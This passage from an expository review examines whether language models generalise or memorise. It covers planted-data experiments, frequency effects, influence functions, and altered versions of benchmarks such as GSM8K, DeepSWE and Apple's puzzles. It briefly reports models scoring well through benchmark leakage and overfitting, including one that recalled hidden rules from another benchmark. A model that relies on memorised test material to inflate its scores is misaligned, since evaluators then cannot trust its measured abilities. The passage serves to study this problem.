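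Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to two design choices. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring numbers are close together, and did so only roughly. It could also use every earlier position in the orbit. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise in training to make the models robust, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

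With 100 positions, the network's activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, this reversed. There is a simple reason. Over a short interval Δt, the next position follows from the last two and the acceleration a:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

A model that has only two positions must work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that has the whole orbit can continue the ellipse, and this gave better predictions. Ordinary prediction training therefore favored Kepler's method over Newton's. The model with the whole orbit learned a true regularity, but not the one that would transfer to a new physical problem.

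### Stored facts that a model cannot use

As with rules, a model can store facts that it cannot use for a new task. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 with biographies of 100,000 invented people. The biographies gave details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a model on all the biographies and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half.

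A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the new questions. It answered most of them when the training data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order. With a single version, a model can predict an employer from the exact words before it, but with varied versions it has to connect the employer with the person's name.

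This helps explain why a leaked mathematics problem may not help a model once somebody rewords it. It also means that a model may contain a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly, and may recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. Bordt and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a model needs many paraphrases of a fact to remember it. Even then, it may learn little. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeatedly adjusted how often invented facts appeared in training to get the model to learn them, and by the end it answered 25% of the questions about them correctly.

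### Removing a construction from English

Othello and invented biographies are much tidier than real language. For their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald used real language but removed part of it. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which English speakers accept even though they are rare and odd. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, and a number normally comes before the adjective.

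The researchers trained small models on roughly as many words as a person encounters in childhood. They then removed every sentence in which they found the construction used in "a beautiful five days" and trained new models from scratch. The new models could not have stored examples of the construction, but they still rated "a beautiful five days" as more probable than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". They did so less reliably than the models trained with those sentences included.

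When the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days", which combine "a" with a plural noun, the models learned the rare construction less well. This suggests that they had learned it partly from those phrases. Among models whose training data did include the construction, those trained on examples with a greater variety of words were better at accepting new ones.

A search for a grammatical pattern can miss some cases, so a few examples may have remained in the training data. It is also much harder to delete the examples that teach an ability than those that contain a phrase. Researchers can remove "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, but nobody would know which sentences to remove to test whether a model could learn to reason without seeing any reasoning.

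### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that next-token training can produce models that solve only the exact problems they have seen, as well as models that can handle a quarter of the Othello game tree that was missing from their training data. The outcome depended largely on whether the training examples were varied, how often they recurred, and whether a shortcut predicted the next token just as well.

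It is harder to say where a frontier model falls between the extremes, because larger models gain more from test questions in their training data, while training on more text reduces that gain. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. *Hubble* (2025), a set of open models with planted passages and test questions, confirmed the effect of more text in models with up to 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. Frontier models have far more weights and training text, and no published experiment shows which effect is larger at that scale.

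The artificial worlds also contain less information than the web, which puts models trained on them at a disadvantage. The orbit model was trained only on positions. A large language model has been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law without rediscovering it from data, so a small model's failure to rediscover the law is weak evidence about whether a large model can apply it. But textbooks also contain the answers to many standard exercises, so a good score on those exercises is weak evidence that a large model can apply the law.

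Developers of large models could measure some of these effects themselves by including a random half of a new benchmark in one training run and comparing the model's scores on the two halves. Singh suggests that benchmark builders keep private variants of their tasks, measure how much exposure to a test raises scores before they publish it, and repeat the measurement as new models appear.

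## Studies that trace abilities to the training data

Researchers can work backwards from a finished model instead of training small models on planted questions. If the model's training text is public, they can search it for whatever separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. It is easiest to count occurrences of a number, a person or an object.

### Common and rare numbers

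Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, on simple arithmetic. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, its public training corpus. They then had the model multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and compared its accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths:

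$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{top }10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom }10\%)$$

With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of multiplication problems right overall, and the gap Δ was 78 points. On addition problems, it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between the numbers 23 and 24.

Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with any number. But common numbers tend to be small or round, and people also find 20 × 30 easier than 23 × 37. The researchers made no causal claim and allowed that other factors might explain why models did better with common numbers.

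A model could also have a sound procedure for arithmetic but represent rarer numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, could read a number's value from the internal representations of several open models with near-perfect accuracy. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. A frequency effect may therefore come from more training on common numbers as well as from memorised sums.

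No one seems to have published a repeat of the multiplication test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Two-digit products would probably be too easy, because a model that gets everything right has no gap to measure. When GPT-J was given eight examples of converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it was 99.6% accurate and the gap disappeared.

### Facts and the documents that contain them

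In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

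The count of matching documents is a crude measure. The researchers read a sample of 300 and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about obscure people might also be harder for other reasons, so the researchers checked how well human annotators answered when given the background text. The annotators did best on the rarest topics, which makes it unlikely that the rare questions were just confusing.

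They also retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the right answers.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer open models. Models in the OLMo 2 family, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, were more accurate about people and things that their training text mentions more often. The name used in the question also mattered. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It made the opposite mistake with the footballer José García Castro, getting his sport wrong under his full name but right under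 his nickname, Pepillo II.

Nishida and colleagues separated how often a particular name occurs from how often the person or thing occurs under any name. With the name's frequency held constant, the frequency of the person or thing correlated with accuracy at 0.13 in the smallest OLMo 2 model and 0.06 in the largest. These correlations are weak, but they understate the total effect of frequency because they exclude any effect the two counts share.

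*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that document counts also predict how simply OLMo 3 7B, released in late 2025, encodes a type of relation. This simplicity is a measure of the model's internals, not of how many questions it answers correctly.

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts competitively. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the models of 2022 and assumes that the model must answer from memory. They also found that giving a model a relevant document greatly reduces its need to have seen many such documents in training, so the estimate has little bearing on current models that can search the web.

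### Answers that are unlikely text

Frequency in the training data can matter even when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text. They tested GPT-4 on tasks with only one right answer, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

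The task itself can also be common or rare. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times as common on the web as ones that shift them by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a 13-place cipher, but decoded the 12-place version of the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule gives a plausible reason for such errors. If x is the coded message and y a possible answer, then

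$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose that a model's unreliable decoding makes the right sentence fit the message 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 50 times as common. The model will then favour the wrong sentence by 5 to 2. With accurate decoding, no wrong sentence would fit at all, however common it was. On this account, the errors suggest that the model has a decoding procedure but an unreliable one.

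In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They report that it decoded 92% of ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both groups, but the gap between its two scores was no smaller than GPT-4's.

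The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from the second letters (99.9%), although it used many more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model again did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

There seems to be no later retest, so it is unclear how much of either effect remains in the models of 2025 and 2026. A retest would again need tasks hard enough for the models to make mistakes.

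### Pictures of rare things

Developers of image-text models such as CLIP often report "zero-shot" results, meaning that the model sorts pictures into categories without further training on those categories. The term suggests that the categories are new to the model. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the categories really are new.

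They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and searched five training sets for pairs in which both the picture and the caption matched the concept. Ten CLIP models and 24 image generators all followed much the same pattern:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\log_{10} n$$

Here n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b are constants for each model and test. If b is 5 points, each 10-point gain in accuracy takes 100 times as many matching pairs.

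A training set with more pictures of a concept probably also contains more near copies of the test pictures, which could explain the relation between frequency and accuracy. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most like the tests from a set of 200 million and examined a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. The models therefore benefited from near copies but also learned categories from examples, though inefficiently.

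Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Some of that drop may have little to do with rarity, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other snakes. The gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that the relation still appears in a CLIP-type model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, although some common categories have low scores. Showing the model rare concepts more often improved its accuracy on them, even though it used half as many training samples as a comparison model. Developers can therefore reduce the effect without collecting exponentially more pictures.

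Unusual combinations are a separate problem, because a model may have seen many examples of each of two objects but few of the two together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this by comparing how often two concepts appear in the same caption with how often they would by chance. Accuracy rises with this measure in CLIP and in larger models built on it.

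### Following a skill through training

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models to study how they learn to answer questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?"

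A model could answer by knowing the countries' areas. It could also pick whichever country its training text mentions more often, or always pick the one in a certain position in the question. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a formula to the model's choices:

$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\left(b_0 + b_1\ln\frac{n_1}{n_2} + b_2\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, n is how often the text so far has mentioned each country, and v is that country's area. The constant b₀ represents a preference for one position. The researchers then removed each part of the formula in turn and measured how much worse it predicted the model's choices.

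The models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, then the one in a particular position. The two smaller models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, never began to compare areas. The 13-billion model did so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so a model that picks the more frequent name will often be right about which country is larger. Asking which is smaller exposes this shortcut. Chan and colleagues tested nine kinds of comparison in both directions. At the first checkpoint, the largest model relied mainly on frequency in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent one is usually wrong.

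When the researchers trained small models on data in which countries appeared more equally often, the models relied less on the frequency shortcut and learned the right method sooner. But even after a model learned to compare areas, it was still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

Other researchers have used checkpoints to study the order in which skills appear. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four open families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, on 91 small tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task.

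Models learned skills in a similar order even when they were trained on different data. They learned copying early, then simple changes to words, and later translation and multi-step problems. Across pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody arranged the training text to teach the skills in that order.

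In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts, as expected if the model builds the combined skill from them. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. However, the 54 cases include ties, and the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, which means that many skills learned at different times could appear to arrive together.

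The agreement between models also depends on the fixed pass mark. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a mark early without being good at the task. The shared order may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. Either way, the order alone does not show which text taught a model any of them.

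### Estimating the effect of one document

To find out whether a document contributed to an answer, one could remove it, train the model again and compare. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model by calculating how its output would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

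L(x) is the model's loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. Each ∇ shows how the quantity after it changes with each of the model's weights. H describes how the slope of the total training loss changes as the weights move, and its inverse is used to estimate how the weights would change if the document counted more in training. If I(x) is positive, that change should make the answer more likely.

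A model with a single weight shows how the estimate can go wrong. If training sets the weight to the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, the weight is 10. The influence calculation predicts that removing the 30 would lower it to 6, but the average of the other four numbers is 5. The method calculates the effect of slightly reducing an item's share in training, then assumes that removing the item entirely would have a proportionally larger effect.

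For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it too. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues approximated H for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

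| Where the researchers looked | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: answer in the top 500 documents | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Mathematical questions: answer in the top 500 documents | 2 occurrences | none |
| Slope questions: method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

One influential document for the slope questions contained JavaScript code that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions each depended on a different set of documents. The researchers concluded that the models had learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them, rather than retrieving the answers.

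For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found steps of the answer in sampled documents that ranked outside the top 500. So at least for arithmetic, gaps in the sample mostly don't explain why the top documents lacked the answers.

That is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, at least for simple arithmetic. If a model has stored "3 × 7 = 21" from thousands of pages, it predicts the line almost perfectly and one more copy hardly changes its weights, so each copy has little influence even if the model recalls the answer from memory. The slope questions are better evidence because they combine several numbers, and few pages will contain the same combination.

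The 5 million documents also contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rarer documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the top documents were so relevant, but they say their evidence is not proof. They also left out the fine-tuning data and chose kinds of problems that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The study therefore supports a claim about easy mathematics in two models, not about reasoning in general.

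### How far to trust influence estimates

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and training again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

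*Under the Influence* (2026) criticizes earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, for not explicitly verifying that the top-ranked documents had the relevant property, since a document can rank highly because it shares some incidental feature with the question. The criticism seems a little harsh, since Ruis and colleagues searched those documents for answers and procedures and read many of them. They also repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. But reading only the top-ranked documents cannot show how many equally relevant ones the method ranked lower.

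Retraining is still the best check, but it takes a lot of computation even for narrow questions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to validate its estimates by retraining.

### Searching for the words of an answer

Searching the training text for the answer's wording takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, compares an OLMo model's answer with its training text and marks long passages that occur there word for word. A user can then open the matching documents and see, for instance, whether a surprising claim came from a reference work or a joke.

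As with searches for leaked test questions, a match in the training data may be only a stock phrase, and the search misses sources that use different words. *LMEnt* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens in which 400 million mentions of people, places and other things are identified. A researcher can use it to find passages about a person even when the passages do not repeat the name in the question.

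All these methods require access to the training data. Cohere keeps its pretraining data private, but Ruis, who led the study of its models, was working there at the time. Outsiders studying closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can at best use a term's frequency on the public web as a rough substitute.

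## Tests with altered, new or open-ended questions

People who cannot see a model's training data can still investigate how it solves a problem by changing the problem in ways that don't affect the general procedure for solving it. A model that uses the general procedure should do about as well on the changed version, while one that has memorized the original or relies on a shortcut tied to the usual wording may do much worse.

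### Four versions of one problem

Suppose that the first problem in this table is all over the web and that somebody has just written the other three.

| Version | Problem | Answer | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? | 18 | The model lacks the method or slipped in using it |
| Reworded | After selling 30 rolls, how many does a baker still have from 6 full trays that held 8 apiece? | 18 | It depends on the familiar wording, or misread the new one |
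| Renumbered | A baker fills 7 trays with 13 rolls each and sells 46 rolls. How many are left? | 45 | It recalled the old answer, or its arithmetic is weak |
| With a distractor | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. Five of the remaining rolls have sesame seeds. How many are left? | 18 | It tends to use every number in a problem |

The wrong answer often helps to distinguish between these explanations. An answer of 18 to the renumbered problem probably means that the model recalled the original, while 55 more likely means that it failed to borrow when subtracting. In the last problem, 13 would mean that it subtracted the seeded rolls.

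A drop in the score is only informative if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. The way to check is to give both sets to people or models that have seen neither. If a is accuracy, the effect of familiarity is roughly

$$(a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}})_{\text{tested model}}-(a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}})_{\text{unexposed}}$$

If the tested model's score falls from 90% on the original questions to 78% on the altered ones, and the score of a model not exposed to the originals falls from 70% to 65%, something other than difficulty must explain about 7 of the 12 points the tested model lost. Many studies of altered tests report only the tested model's scores.

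### A private replica of GSM8K

GSM8K is the set of school word problems that ERNIE could largely recite. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 2,108 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further audit, they selected 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. They called this set GSM1k and kept it private.

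The new problems were matched to GSM8K in difficulty with unusual care. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 of the new ones. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because they solve hardly any problems of either kind.

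The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone can produce a gap of 3 points between sets of this size, so a small drop in one model means little. But scores fell in almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral, which chance does not explain.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The same was true of Mistral Large, but not of the smaller Mistral models. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of the training data for its largest model only. They inferred that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

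A model that scores lower on new problems may still do more than recite answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions also explain only part of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability, but the rank correlation was just 0.36. One model had among the largest drops despite giving the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had rewarded it for good steps in mathematical solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model GSM8K's patterns of reasoning without showing it the questions. Developers can also overfit to a test by collecting similar training problems, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

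### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, and changing the numbers made more. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B hardly dropped.

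Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that each model's score varied considerably between versions of the test. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. They considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, since the steps needed never changed. But chance alone could produce gaps this large on a test of 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised a similar objection in 2025. The variation shows that the models made mistakes, but this was already clear from their average scores.

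The lower scores of 21 of the 25 models on the variants are harder to dismiss as noise, but the 25 results are not independent. All the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the variants, most models would score lower on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers from similar ranges to prevent this.

The researchers then made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One longer version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and the next also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Accuracy fell faster with each addition, which the researchers took as support for the view that models match patterns rather than reason formally. That conclusion seems too strong, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and a conditional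 discount is a different kind of step from another multiplication.

Their best-known test added irrelevant facts. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini lost over 65 points on problems like this, and even o1-preview, the strongest model tested, did significantly worse. Most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact.

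This is good evidence that the models of 2024 often turned a number into an operation without checking whether it mattered. It is less clear how much of the drop is specific to models. Pupils learn to expect every number in a school problem to have a use, because nearly all of them do. The test was not given to a group of people, which would have shown how often they also subtract the small kiwis.

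A 2026 study shows how easily rewording tests can go wrong. Reddy M and Karmakar, whose searches for leaked MMLU questions gave very different estimates, also had GPT-4o reword about 100 of the questions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o's own score rose by 9 points on its paraphrases, possibly because it had made the questions easier for itself. The results by subject also imply an average of 66.0% on the original questions, not the reported 61.5%. The reported drops of 20 points in law and ethics are weak evidence because each subject had only about 16 questions.

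### What current models do with easy questions

By the middle of 2024, the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, so replicas of it can no longer distinguish between them. The kiwi problem has been reprinted so often that a correct answer to it is weak evidence of a model's ability.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new, easy questions for current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The team at Google ran 18 models several times on each prompt.

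The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least some of the time. When a family counted only if a model succeeded on every run of every variant, their average fell to 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

If a model has a 97% chance on each attempt, and a family requires four runs of four prompts, independent mistakes would leave only

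$$0.97^{16}\approx 0.61$$

or 61% of families without an error. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families while most are completely reliable. About 73% of all wrong answers were on tasks of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

The failure rates are not typical of easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five slightly older models had failed it in four tries. They did find weak spots, but the models they tested have otherwise largely stopped making the errors seen in 2024.

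### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the rules of tasks rather than just the numbers in them. It tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form that calls for the same kind of reasoning. In the counterfactual versions, the models had to add in base 9, predict the output of a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

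In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 45 and 36, one first adds 5 and 6. The sum is eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 82, compared with 81 in base 10. A model that has learned how carrying works only needs to replace ten with nine.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It generally did better than chance under the changed rules, so some of what it had learned transferred, but less than its usual scores suggested. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11.

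Wu and colleagues tested whether models failed because they had not understood the new rule. They added simple comprehension checks, such as asking for the number after a given one in base 9. Models often passed the check and still failed the task.

This control doesn't make the two tasks equally hard. Most adults also add much more slowly in base 9, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that people would do worse without time to think. The models in the study are three years old and had little training in long reasoning. OpenAI's o1 later did far better than GPT-4 on rare ciphers, a similar task, so newer models have probably narrowed this gap as well.

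### Coding tasks with changed requirements

The most recent tests of this kind use programming tasks. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which modifies 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. They changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many models' scores fell sharply.

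*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two models, with four attempts at each original task and two at each modified one.

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Even if repeated attempts at a task added no information, Kimi's drop would be about 2.5 times its standard error and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. But the difference between the two drops is well within the noise, so the figures give no reason to think that Kimi is more overfitted than DeepSeek, even though Kimi recalled hidden rules from another benchmark.

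Qin and colleagues suggest that the models have been fitted to particular benchmarks. The DeepSWE benchmark should have been fairly safe from this. According to the research group Epoch AI, all 113 of its tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never submitted to the projects concerned, so no crawler could have collected them there. Model developers could still have trained on similar tasks, or on the benchmark itself once it was public.

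The modified tasks may also be harder. Even an easy request, such as using lowercase filenames, adds one more thing to get wrong, and new starting code may need a more awkward solution. New tests can also have faults, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench, and a task with a faulty test lowers every model's score.

Giving both versions to programmers who know neither would help show whether one is harder, as would running models whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. If those models also lost about 14 points, difficulty would be the likely cause. The replication has no such comparison. Benchmark designers could do better by writing two versions of every task at the start and choosing at random which to publish. Any gap that appeared later would then be due to exposure, as with randomly planted questions.

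### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A badly matched difficulty can do more damage than a leak. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models trained to reason at length on four kinds of puzzle. Puzzles seemed ideal because the experimenters could make them larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of N discs needs at least

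$$2^N-1$$

moves. The models did well on small puzzles, and their accuracy then collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. They also used fewer reasoning tokens near the point of collapse, and supplying the algorithm didn't help. The paper became famous as evidence that such models do not really reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points were important.

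One objection was about the length of the answers. The Apple team required every move in full and allowed 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, so no model could have written out a solution for 13 or more discs, however well it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one.

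The other was about a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people. The Apple team included such cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

The reply didn't fully explain the failures, since models were already failing at the Tower of Hanoi with about ten discs, which takes some 10,000 tokens. A single wrong move makes the whole answer count as wrong, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish 8 discs 77% of the time, 10 discs 36% of the time and 15 discs practically never. A smooth increase in length therefore looks like a sudden loss of ability. Asking for a program instead of the moves also changes the task, because the standard program is in many textbooks and a model may have memorised it.

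Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles a few weeks later in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models could handle river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable ones. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 discs, even when they could work in stages, so the output limit only partly explained their failures.

All of these models are now obsolete, but the dispute is still useful to anyone designing a test of this kind, because a few simple checks would have prevented most of it. A test designer can use a solver program to confirm that every puzzle has a solution, and simple arithmetic to check that the answer fits within the output limit. Scoring each move separately would also have distinguished a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves from one that cannot work out the moves at all.

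### Questions about pictures that are not there

An especially simple way to alter a question about an image is to leave the image out. If a model still answers correctly, it did not need the image.

Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that a model could do well on some questions in a popular set about photographs without using the pictures. If it answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", it would be right 87% of the time, because people tended to ask about things that were there. They rebalanced the set by finding, for many questions, a similar photograph with a different answer.

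Newer benchmarks had the same weakness. Lin Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs, without seeing any of the pictures. Guessing would have scored far lower. Some of the questions can be answered from their text alone, and others may have leaked into training data. To distinguish these two causes, the researchers compared three scores: the model's score with pictures, its score without them, and the score of the language model it was built on.

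$$\text{visual gain}=S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}},\qquad \text{leak}=\max(0,\;S_{\text{without}}-S_{\text{language model}})$$

If a question needs no picture, the original language model should be able to answer it too. If adding vision improves a model's answers even when it is shown no pictures, its training on images probably included the questions or very similar ones. Additional text in that training could also explain the improvement, so the second formula can estimate leakage but can't prove it.

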